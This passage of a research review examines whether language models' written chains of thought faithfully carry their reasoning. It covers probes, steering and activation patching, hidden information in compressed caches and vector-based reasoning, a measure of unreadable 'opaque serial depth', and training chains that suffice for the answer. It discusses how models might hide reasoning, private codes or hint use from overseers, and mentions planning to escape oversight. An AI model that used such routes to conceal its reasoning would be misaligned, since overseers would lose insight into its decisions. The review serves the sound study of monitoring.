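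The score for the answer also rose with the model's uncertainty, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across the models and datasets. A difference in score between two models may therefore partly reflect how confident they are. Jia and colleagues found a similar problem with KL-DE. The answer's score had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct.

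## Is the answer already settled before the reasoning is written?

A model may already have an answer by the time it finishes reading the prompt, which would explain some of the prompt's direct effects on the final answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the view that models plan their reasoning internally before they write it with the view that transformers still depend on the written steps.

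### Probes at the last token before the chain

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a model's internal vectors by taking a weighted sum of their entries. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used probes to predict whether a model would eventually answer yes or no. For 500 training questions per task, they recorded the vector at the last token before the chain, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the vectors that preceded a yes and those that preceded a no, and took the difference:

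w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and w. The AUC is the probability that a random question whose final answer is yes scores higher than a random question whose final answer is no. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Cox and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and check a conclusion about the order of three objects. The researchers also took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced its chain of thought with either three dots or an altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

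| Task | AUC before the chain | Answers that changed with dots | Answers that changed with a mistaken chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgement | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning was written, and the models rarely needed the chain of thought to reach it. Yet a mistaken chain of thought changed the answer more than half the time. The early answer was a default that the written reasoning could still change, so it was not fully settled.

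A probe's failure to find the answer does little to show that the model hasn't already settled on one. On logical deduction the probes were fairly weak, but the models still gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time without their chains of thought. They could often get the answer from the prompt even though the probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations at one token, did not detect it clearly.

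When a probe succeeds, it shows that information about the answer is present at a position to which later tokens can attend. A path around the text is therefore available, and it needs no hidden state. This does not show that the model uses the path, because the same AUC could arise in several ways:

- The model takes the early answer directly from the prompt's vectors when it writes A, whatever the chain contains.
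- The early answer shapes the chain, and the chain then determines A.
- The chain works out the answer afresh and agrees with the early answer because both respond to the same question.

Only direct use of the early answer contradicts the carrier claim. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to intervene.

### Steering the answer

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w at the layer where the probe worked best, for every token t after the prompt:

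x_t → x_t + αw

A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. They started from questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer, which flipped more than half of the answers. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. This also flipped many answers, levelling off near 50 percent, the rate expected if the disturbance leaves the model guessing between two options. The evidence for w is therefore that pushing along it flipped more answers than the control did for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models.

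Cox and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini classify the chains that led to flipped answers. Some invented support for the wrong answer, which they call confabulation. In a puzzle about golfers, one model read that Mel finished above Ada and concluded that Ada finished above Mel. Other chains had true premises and a conclusion that did not follow. One stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. But in a random sample of 200 classified chains, 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, compared with 47 confabulations and 40 with true premises. The most common result of steering was broken reasoning. (A second round of classification gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time.)

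Confabulation is compatible with the carrier claim, because the written reasoning leads to the wrong answer. The lime example is harder to reconcile with the claim, and Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence of a path that bypasses the written reasoning. However, they steered every token after the prompt, including those just before the answer. Steering those last tokens could have changed the answer even if the early answer had no effect.

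The method also failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Steering did no better than the control, even on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that such training makes the answer depend more on the chain of thought, but acknowledge that a different steering method might work.

### Arithmetic worked out in the text

A more direct test would change only the prompt's vectors and keep the text of the chain fixed. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did this with problems such as

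A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

Three worked examples showed the models how to restate the equations, write B = 5, substitute it, and finish with A = 6. The models solved nearly all the problems in this format.

Kudo and colleagues first trained a separate probe for each layer and token position to predict the value of each variable, always a single digit. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. Across nine models, the best probe at any position before the chain of thought predicted the final answer correctly only 18 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 100 percent for the best probe during the chain. For B, which takes one addition to compute, the best probe before the chain was correct 29 to 67 percent of the time.

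They then used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another. They saved the vectors from a run on a second problem, pasted a block of them into the run on the first, and checked whether the model gave the second problem's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching parts of the chain could change the final answer this way, while patching the prompt had little effect. Even the partial result B = 5 depended on the chain's copy of "B = 2 + 3" and hardly at all on the same equation in the prompt. In most of the other model families, this partial result depended weakly on the prompt.

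This is good evidence that the carrier claim roughly holds for these problems, but these problems favour the claim. The chain ends with "A = 1 + 5, A =" just before the model answers, so the model only has to do one easy addition and needs nothing more from the prompt. Each patch also covered only one equation and four layers, so information stored in several places could have survived.

Kudo and colleagues argue that their results do not conflict with those of Cox and colleagues. Models can judge sentences about sport by recalling facts, but they have to work out the arithmetic. They also have to work out logical deductions, the task on which Cox and colleagues' probes did worst.

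### Features used with and without a chain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a run in which the model answers at once with a run in which it answers after a chain. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. At the position of the answer, they identified the features that were active in both runs, removed them from the run without a chain, and measured the drop in the probability of its answer:

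Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removal)

Across five models and four sets of questions, this drop was nearly as large as the drop from removing the same number of the most active features. Removing random other features had almost no effect. The shared features were about as important in the run with a chain.

Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as a sign that the chain is faithful, but a chain that had no effect on the answer could also produce one. If the model took its answer from the prompt in both runs, it would probably use many of the same features in both, and removing them would lower the probability of the answer. Wang and colleagues also kept only questions on which the two runs agreed, which excludes every case where the chain changed the answer. Their results show that the two ways of answering share important features, but not whether the model settled on its answer early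 or worked it out in the text.

### When the answer stops changing

Forced answers provide another measure of early commitment, without any need to read activations. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* takes the sequence of forced answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ and finds the last change:

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

If the answer never changes, t* is set to −1. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. This average varies widely between tasks.

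| Task | Forced answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Forced answer never changed, GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

Cutting almost all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the mathematics. Part of this difference comes from the format, since a guess among four options will match the final answer fairly often by chance.

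A model can give the same answer throughout its reasoning without having good grounds for it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the forced answer never changed for 39.2 percent of questions, but overall accuracy was only 5.2 percent. The model therefore kept the same wrong answer throughout on at least 34 percent of the questions.

The text after the last change isn't necessarily redundant either. If a model checks a calculation and the check succeeds, the forced answer stays the same, but a failed check might have changed it. t* is known only in hindsight. *Reasoning Theater* describes a question about Python 3 on which a probe assigned 90 percent confidence to an answer based on Python 2. At the 38th step, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and the chain's answer and the probe's answer both changed.

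*Reasoning Theater* also offers the clearest evidence that difficulty matters. It compares how fast accuracy rises, as the chain grows, for a probe reading the activations and for a language model reading only the text. A large gap between the two rates suggests that the model already had an answer before the chain revealed it. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, and 0.012 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so early answers remained fairly common on the harder set. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90 percent confident from the first step to the last. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times.

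Difficulty also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could generally decode the answer to MMLU-Redux questions earlier in larger models, so a large model may not need a chain that a small one does.

When the prompt contains a hint, a problem's difficulty is weaker evidence that the answer was not settled before the reasoning, because a model that cannot solve the problem without writing can still copy the answer it was given. The studies in which early answers were rare used prompts without hints, so they don't show whether a model would ignore one.

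### What models can solve without writing

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive steps before it writes the next token. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation an architecture allows outside readable text. It calls the measure an imperfect proxy, partly because the measure doesn't reflect some training choices that affect how interpretable the written reasoning is.

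Even two steps of reasoning can be difficult for a model that doesn't write down the first. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's years of birth. When a question required a single fact, every model was right at least 99.1 percent of the time. When the model first had to identify another person, without writing the name, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 percent. Larger models trained on more data may do better.

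The strongest current models also rely on written reasoning for hard problems. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, did substantially better on competition mathematics, science and programming with reasoning than without it, and that Astra handles elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. A short chain from such a model can therefore omit steps that a weaker model would need to write.

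ryan_greenblatt (2025) measured this ability in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* by giving models easy mathematics problems to answer immediately. A model's score is the time a human needs to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. The human times are rough because Claude Opus 4.5 estimated them.

Experimenters also need to check that a model told not to reason complies. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues told two versions of Qwen3-4B not to reason. The ordinary version still wrote about 24 tokens of reasoning on average, and the version trained to reason wrote about 575.

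## Where can information sit outside the written text?

As long as a plain transformer keeps all its text, its stored activations hold no information beyond what is in that text. But if someone deletes part of the text and keeps activations that the model computed while that part was still there, those activations can hold information that the remaining text lacks. Engineers have a reason to do this, because the cache grows with every token and a long chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

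### Summaries that outlast the reasoning

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning in blocks. After each block, the model writes a memento, a short summary of the results it will need later. The software then removes the block from the cache, so the model can attend only to the prompt, the summaries and the current block. Blocks in the training data averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries about 194. On competition mathematics, the method cut the peak size of Qwen3-8B's cache by about 60 percent.

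The summary's own keys and values stay in the cache, and the model computed them while it could still attend to the block. Call the blocks T₁, T₂ and so on, and the summaries M₁, M₂ and so on. Once the software has removed block i, the remaining text is

P, M₁, …, Mᵢ

but the activations stored for Mᵢ depend on

P, T₁, M₁, …, Tᵢ, Mᵢ

The earlier blocks belong on the second list because Mᵢ attends to the earlier summaries, and each summary's activations depend on the block it summarizes. Two different blocks followed by the same summary can therefore leave the same text but different activations. The deleted request for an answer in French was an invented example, but in MEMENTO this can happen after every block.

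The model wrote the deleted words, so a log can preserve them. Anyone with the full log, the weights and the rule for removing blocks could recompute the activations, apart from rounding. The deleted blocks leave information in the activations that is missing from the shortened text but not from the full log, so an overseer who reads only the summaries will miss some of it.

### Re-encoding the summaries

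To test whether the model uses this extra information, Kontonis and colleagues ran the same trained version of Qwen3-8B in two ways on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In the normal runs, the summaries kept their original activations. In the other runs, the software discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone. The summaries' wording stayed the same, but their activations no longer contained anything from the blocks. Accuracy fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent.

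The text is identical only at the moment of re-encoding. The model then writes the next block using the new activations, so later blocks and summaries can differ from what it would otherwise have written. The drop of 15.3 percentage points is the accumulated effect of several re-encodings.

The normal figure averages 64 attempts per problem and the re-encoded figure averages 8, but sampling chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. If all the attempts were independent, the standard errors would be about 1.1 and 3.2 points, and the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors.

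The small number of problems is a greater concern. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ABRIDGEKV* that a comparison on a single set of 30 problems is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. When they retrained a model on a different random draw from the same data, its score on AIME 2024 changed significantly. A 15-point gap is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it could be larger or smaller on other problems or after another training run.

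It is less certain how much of the drop comes from lost information. Kontonis and colleagues first trained the model with attention to all the text, then with a mask that hid each block once its summary was complete. In both stages, the summaries' activations included information from the blocks, so the model never practised continuing from re-encoded summaries. It may do worse with this unfamiliar input even when a summary leaves nothing out. Training also did little to encourage complete summaries, because it did not penalise omissions that the activations made up for. A model trained to continue from re-encoded text, as some have been, might show a much smaller drop.

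### A passcode in a deleted block

Kontonis and colleagues also tested what the remaining activations contain. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of an existing solution without changing the wording of the summaries. They ran the model over this text, removing blocks as usual, and trained a small neural network to read the digits from a summary's keys and values. No passcode appeared in both training and test sets. Guessing would get 10 percent of the digits right.

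| Summary that the probe read | Digits correct, Qwen3-8B | Digits correct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Second, which could attend to the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third, written after the passcode's removal | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| First, written before the passcode | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The first summary is a control, because its activations cannot depend on later text. Neither the third summary nor the block before it could attend to the passcode, yet the probe recovered about a quarter of the digits. The information must have come through the second summary's activations.

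Results from different layers support this explanation. Each transfer from one token to another takes a layer, so information that needs several transfers should be scarce in the early layers. For the third summary in Qwen3-8B, the probe identified 10.8 percent of the digits correctly at the fourth layer and 26.5 percent at the last.

Kontonis and colleagues found a similar leak in a four-layer toy transformer trained on blocks of digits followed by running totals. The probe's accuracy after a block's removal stayed at 17 to 19 percent throughout training, while the model's task accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent. They conclude that the leak comes from the architecture and that models do not have to learn it. However, the running totals depend on the digits, so the probe may have got some of its information from the written tokens.

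The passcode's survival shows that the activations can carry information past a deletion. Because the passcode is irrelevant to the mathematics problem, its survival doesn't show that the model uses such information. The evidence for that comes from the re-encoding experiment.

### How this compares with a causal break

In a causal break, physicists replace a system's visible state and check whether its future still depends on its past. The remaining text corresponds to the visible state, and the cache to the environment. Re-encoding the text keeps the visible state and clears the environment, much as Sevetlidis and Pavlidis reset the optimizer between two stages of training. If the model's future output depended only on the remaining text, clearing the cache would change that output only by rounding error. Kontonis and colleagues do not draw this comparison with physics, but it follows from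 the definitions.

Their experiment is probably the closest published analogue for written reasoning, because it keeps the text fixed and changes only activations that the system would otherwise have used. Kudo and colleagues instead pasted activations from one arithmetic problem into another, creating a combination that could not have arisen in normal use.

A causal break in its original form would place the same summary after several different blocks and compare the resulting answers. The passcode experiment also varies the history this way, but it measures what a separate network can read rather than what the model does next.

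Cai and colleagues measured the model's own behaviour in a related system, AbridgeKV. It replaces the cache for each block of 512 tokens with the activations of pause tokens, which the model processes without producing output. The pause tokens are the same whatever the block contained, so only their activations can carry information about it. On 446 competition problems, AbridgeKV scored 43.0 percent with a quarter of the cache, compared with 43.8 percent for the same model trained with a full cache. This difference could be due to chance.

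Cai and colleagues inserted a sentence defining a random four-digit value into one block of a solution, then prompted the model for that value one to eight blocks later. The model reproduced it in 73 percent of 372 cases, compared with 98 percent for the model with a full cache. It never reproduced the value when they removed that block's pause-token activations.

They also looked at numbers that the model had written in one block and reused in the next. With the correct activations, the model gave a number's later digits a probability of 0.99. The probability fell to about 0.69 whether they removed the activations or replaced them with those of another block. The replacement activations are a familiar kind of input with the wrong content, so unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation here than it is for MEMENTO's re-encoded summaries.

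### Moving activations into a run without reasoning

Activations from a chain of thought can also affect a run that has no chain. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for the answer alone. They then replaced the vector at the end of the answer-only prompt with the vector for one token of the chain, taken from the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the chain at about half the layers.

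| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy with the answer alone | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Average success of a patch in the middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Problems for which at least one patch succeeded | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row is weak evidence because each problem allows so many attempts. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a chain of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 patches. If each had an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99 percent of problems. The average success rate is more informative. For Llama, it is well above the accuracy without a patch but far below the accuracy with a full chain. As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors used in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7 percent of these patches still produced the correct answer.

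The paper concludes that individual vectors in the chain often contain enough information to solve the problem. But many of the successes could instead come from reasoning that the model wrote after the patch. It could write up to 400 tokens, and it sometimes reasoned step by step even though it was asked for only an answer. Llama was right 62.5 percent of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8 percent of the time when it went straight to an answer. Vectors from the first quarter of the chain worked best, although most of the calculation usually comes later, so these vectors may mainly have carried the instruction to reason.

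Fresh attempts could also explain why at least one patch succeeded on all but six of the roughly 200 problems that Llama's original chain got wrong. Patching in vectors from a different problem's chain could test this, because those vectors could carry the instruction to reason but not the solution.

The results under a tight length limit are harder to explain this way. With fewer than 25 tokens to write, the model has little room for new reasoning, so the vector has to supply much of the solution. Under this limit, vectors from the last quarter of the chain recovered the most answers, but only after a search through at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

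The text of the original run determines every vector that the experimenters moved, so that run has no hidden state. The patched run does have hidden state, because its text contains no trace of the chain the vector came from.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some systems pass information from one reasoning step to the next without putting it into words. A plain transformer uses the vector that leaves its last layer to pick a token, and only that token's entry in a fixed table goes into the first layer at the next step. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the token and feeds the last layer's vector back into the first layer:

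Plain transformer: xₖ₊₁ = E(tokenₖ)
Coconut: xₖ₊₁ = hₖ

Here hₖ is the vector that leaves the last layer at step k, xₖ₊₁ is the vector that enters the first layer at the next step, and E is the table. hₖ can hold far more information than the token. In Gemma 3-4B, it takes up 5,120 bytes at 16 bits per entry, while the token takes up three bytes.

Nobody can read such a vector like a sentence, but it may be possible to recompute it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* that most of these methods use a deterministic rule to get from one vector to the next. The prompt then determines the whole sequence, and someone with the weights could reproduce it by repeating the steps, so the reasoning isn't hidden state in the strict sense.

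Their own system, MarCos, adds chance to the hidden steps. Its state is a set of vectors Nₖ, which it updates once per reasoning step:

Rₖ ~ Normal(μₖ, σₖ)
Nₖ = Thinking(Nₖ₋₁, question, Rₖ)
sₖ = Speaking(Nₖ)

Rₖ is a random vector whose mean μₖ and spread σₖ depend on the question and the previous state, so the same question can lead to different lines of reasoning. The speaking layer translates part of the state into a sentence, sₖ. This sentence does not appear in the equation for the next state, so MarCos can leave out every sentence except the final answer, and rewriting an intermediate sentence would not change the answer.

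MarCos's text does not record Rₖ, whereas a plain transformer's random choices all appear in its text. Two runs could produce the same sentences from different states and then give different answers, so the full-state claim fails. The sentences may still be informative, because Liu and colleagues trained the speaking layer to reproduce the steps of worked solutions. On three sets of school mathematics problems, MarCos matched or beat a transformer that wrote out its reasoning, and ran up to 15.7 times faster. These problems need only a few steps, so the results are limited evidence about harder ones.

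According to Redwood Research, a system could also keep unreadable information in activations that it saves from one session and feeds into a later one, or in its own weights by updating them while it works on a problem. Another method, abstract chain of thought, trains a model to reason with new tokens that have no meaning in any human language. The written record then contains the full state, but a reader cannot understand it.

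### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth measures how many steps of unreadable computation a system can carry out in a row. Unreadable computation is a greater concern when that number is large. Redwood Research takes the idea from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, and makes it precise by treating the whole system as a circuit of up to 10²⁶ gates, where each gate can apply any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. The depth is the length of the longest path that contains no readable token, minimized over all such circuits that compute the same function.

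A token counts as readable under this definition if the model first learned to use it from text or other material that humans understand, and if its developers have not since repurposed it to encode another kind of data. Training also must not treat the token as continuous and pass gradients back through it. The depth stays the same if ordinary training makes a chain of thought garbled.

For a plain transformer with full attention, the depth is roughly

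layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where d is the number of entries in each vector, n is the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Logarithms appear because a circuit can add numbers in pairs. Eight numbers take three rounds of addition, and 2,560 numbers take twelve.

A transformer with the dimensions of Gemma 3-4B has 34 layers and vectors with 2,560 entries. For a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 to the depth of the computation, for a total of 2,788. A looped version that runs all its layers four times per token is four times as deep. If the model instead feeds its last vector back into the first layer, the depth grows with every step.

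| System | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Plain transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 2,788 |
| The same transformer with four loops per token | 11,152 |
| Recurrent version that takes 1,000 steps in vectors | 2,788,000 |

Writing more tokens hardly increases the plain transformer's depth, because each token is readable and so ends the path. Doubling the length of the text adds only one operation per layer, or 34 in total. The cache does not remove this limit, because the computation for later tokens uses a layer's stored activations only at that same layer, then passes the result up to the next. Information therefore moves up a layer with each transfer through the cache, and after the top layer it can continue only as a token.

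The same argument applies to MEMENTO and AbridgeKV, because their stored activations also stay at their own layer. Both have hidden state relative to the remaining text, but their opaque serial depth is no greater than that of an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers. A deterministic version of Coconut has great opaque serial depth but no hidden state in the strict sense. This comparison follows from the definitions and does not appear in any of these papers.

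An architecture can also look recurrent without being very deep. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally passes a state from each token to the next. But a computer can calculate the same result from all the tokens in parallel, which increases depth only logarithmically. Redwood Research therefore rates Mamba as moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

Low depth limits how long a calculation a model can do without writing it down, but the model can still copy a hint from the prompt. Redwood Research is more concerned with tasks such as planning to escape oversight, which it expects to need many successive steps. A shallow model would have to do much of that work in its chain of thought, where an overseer might notice it.

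The measure is also only an upper bound, since a model may never learn to use all the depth its architecture allows. Redwood Research attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misleadingly high figure to a flaw in the definition, which counts long sequences of very small computations in full.

According to Redwood Research, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth, but the developers of closed models do not publish the figures needed to check. GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of it.

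## Can a model be trained to answer from its written reasoning alone?

An operator can make the carrier claim true by construction. After the model writes its chain of thought, the operator deletes the prompt and the stored activations, then re-encodes the chain alone before the model answers. The prompt can then affect the answer only through the text of the chain, so the direct effect is zero for every chain and every pair of prompts. But ordinary chains often leave out information needed to answer, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models to write chains that can be used to answer without the prompt.

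### Rewarding chains that predict the answer

They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. One network does two jobs. It writes a chain C after the prompt P with probability u_θ(C | P), and it gives the correct answer a with probability π_θ(a | C) when it has only the chain. Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The reward for a chain is

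R = ln π_θ(a | C) − ln π′(a | C′)

A frozen copy of the original model writes a baseline chain C′ for the same question, and π′ is the probability that this copy gives the correct answer from C′. If the correct answer has probability 0.6 given the new chain and 0.2 given the baseline chain, the reward is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The model writes several chains for each question. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from each chain's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a score Z. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of three quantities:

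writing loss = −Z ln u_θ(C | P)
answering loss = −Z
drift penalty = 0.1 × D_KL(u_θ ‖ u′)

The writing loss treats Z as a fixed number, so reducing it makes chains with above-average rewards more likely. The answering loss treats Z as a function of the weights, so reducing it makes the network better at predicting the answer from a given chain. Most reinforcement learning of this kind has no answering loss, because the reward doesn't usually depend on the weights.

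The baseline chain has no effect on what the model learns. All the chains in a batch answer the same question and share one baseline, so it shifts every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average reward removes that shift. The baseline only makes the reward easier to interpret, as an improvement over the original model. This follows from the algorithm as Viteri and colleagues describe it, although they present the baseline as a functional part of the algorithm.

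The drift penalty grows as the model's chains become less like those of the original model, u′. It is meant to discourage private codes, in which innocent-looking words stand for the answer. A rough calculation suggests that it would be a weak deterrent on its own. If the original model finds two wordings equally likely, always choosing the one that signals the right bit adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of drift. Signalling one of four options takes two such choices, and multiplying the total by 0.1 gives a penalty of only 0.14. However, the model has little to gain from a code, because it earns the same reward by stating the answer openly.

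### What the trained models write

In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to add fifteen numbers between 1 and 99. Before training, it tended to list the numbers and give a wrong total. After training, it wrote out a running total (1 + 47 = 48, 48 + 35 = 83, and so on up to 761), so its written reasoning contained everything needed for the answer.

In another task, the model saw the first 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, then wrote 50 tokens to prepare for predicting the next 100. Given a passage on cell death, the trained model wrote a condensed copy, while the original model commented on the passage's technical style. The chain can therefore carry the prompt's content by restating it, without any reasoning.

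The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives results for a control model that Viteri and colleagues trained in the same way, except that the prompt stayed in its context while it answered.

| Task | Before training | Trained to answer from the chain alone | Trained to answer from prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
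| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Deleting the prompt costs 3.6 percentage points on average, but nearly all of this comes from MMLU and GSM8K. The differences on the other three tasks are within sampling error. Even the 6-point gap on GSM8K may owe more to the training method than to the missing prompt. When Viteri and colleagues left out the answering loss and still deleted the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K was 62.2 percent, only about a point below the control. (The control might also have done better with a different method.)

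The comparison also leaves out any accuracy lost by limiting the length of the reasoning, because chains for GSM8K could be at most 100 tokens long in the control as well. When Mehrafarin and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step on school mathematics problems, it got 84.6 percent right, far more than either trained version.

The training doesn't always work. It raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, from 13.0 to 71.6 percent on GSM8K, but only from 0.0 to 0.5 percent on adding fifteen numbers.

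### Damaged and borrowed chains

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the trained models depend on their chains by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from either end. On ARC-Challenge, the model without the prompt lost 25.0 percentage points more than the control, averaged over all types and amounts of damage. The extra loss was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

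This is largely a consequence of the design, although they interpret it as stronger causal reliance on the chain. The control still has the question and can use it when the chain is damaged. The addition results fit this explanation. Having the question is little help to a model that can't add fifteen numbers without writing running totals, and on this task the model without the prompt lost 1.5 points less than the control. Replacing a fifth of the characters roughly halved each model's correct answers.

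Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's GSM8K chains to three other models, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, and measured how likely each was to give the correct answer. As training went on, the chains became more useful to all three, as well as to Llama. They argue that GPT-2, which is much smaller and older, could not decipher a sophisticated private code, so the reasoning in the chains must be in ordinary language.

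This is good evidence that the chains state the answer in a form other models can use, but weaker evidence about the steps leading to it. One of the trained chains concludes that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest, and another model could copy 108 without using any of the calculation. The other models' scores would rise during training if the chains stated the correct answer more often.

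The guarantee has the same limit, because a chain can support a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, like the silent chains that Zaman and Srivastava studied. The carrier claim then holds exactly, but an overseer can't learn from the chain where the answer came from. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the chain sufficient for the answer but doesn't make it a record of the model's internal computation. They consider it unlikely that the model works out the answer while processing the question and justifies it afterwards, but the method doesn't prevent this.

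### Hiding the prompt from the answer

A milder restriction keeps the prompt in place but stops the answer tokens from attending to it. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow its chain of thought, then applies this attention mask whenever the model answers a question. The training data includes chains that argue for a wrong answer, which the model must then give. It also includes correct chains after questions with a misleading hint, and correct chains with no question.

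Wang and colleagues prove only that the answer does not depend directly on the question once the chain's vectors are fixed. They acknowledge that those vectors can still carry information from the prompt to the answer. The same is true with the masks that Jia and colleagues use for measurement.

One of their experiments suggests that this route can matter a great deal. On true-or-false questions from StrategyQA, they hid different shares of the question's tokens from the answer, replaced the question with an altered one while keeping the text of the chain, and counted how often the answer changed. With the whole question hidden, 65 percent of answers still changed. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because if the model gives "true" with the same probability p both times, its two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Unless the count includes many unreadable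 answers, some information about the question must have reached the answer, and the chain's vectors are the obvious route.

Wang and colleagues suggest instead that a model loses track of the statement it has to judge when too much of the question is hidden. For their main results on StrategyQA, they hid 80 percent of the question. Swapping the question then changed 48.0 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, up from 38.2 percent for the original model, so by this measure the method made the direct effect larger.

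The method worked much better on multiple-choice questions, where the answer could still attend to the options. On ARC-Challenge, the share of answers that changed fell from 32.4 to 0.8 percent, and accuracy was 86.8 percent, compared with 86.2 percent for the original model. The mask accounted for most of this reduction. Without the special training, it lowered the share to 2.8 percent, though accuracy was 84.4 percent.

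Wang and colleagues also deleted the question and re-encoded the chain, leaving the options visible. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 85.6 percent, which differs from the mask result by 1.2 points and could easily be chance on 500 questions. They prefer the mask because swapping the question changed 18.0 percent of answers after deletion, more than with the mask. But deletion leaves the question fewer ways to affect the answer than the mask does, so something else must explain the higher figure. The altered questions may have come with altered options, or the model may have been less certain of its answers and so varied more between attempts.

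### Changing only how the model learns

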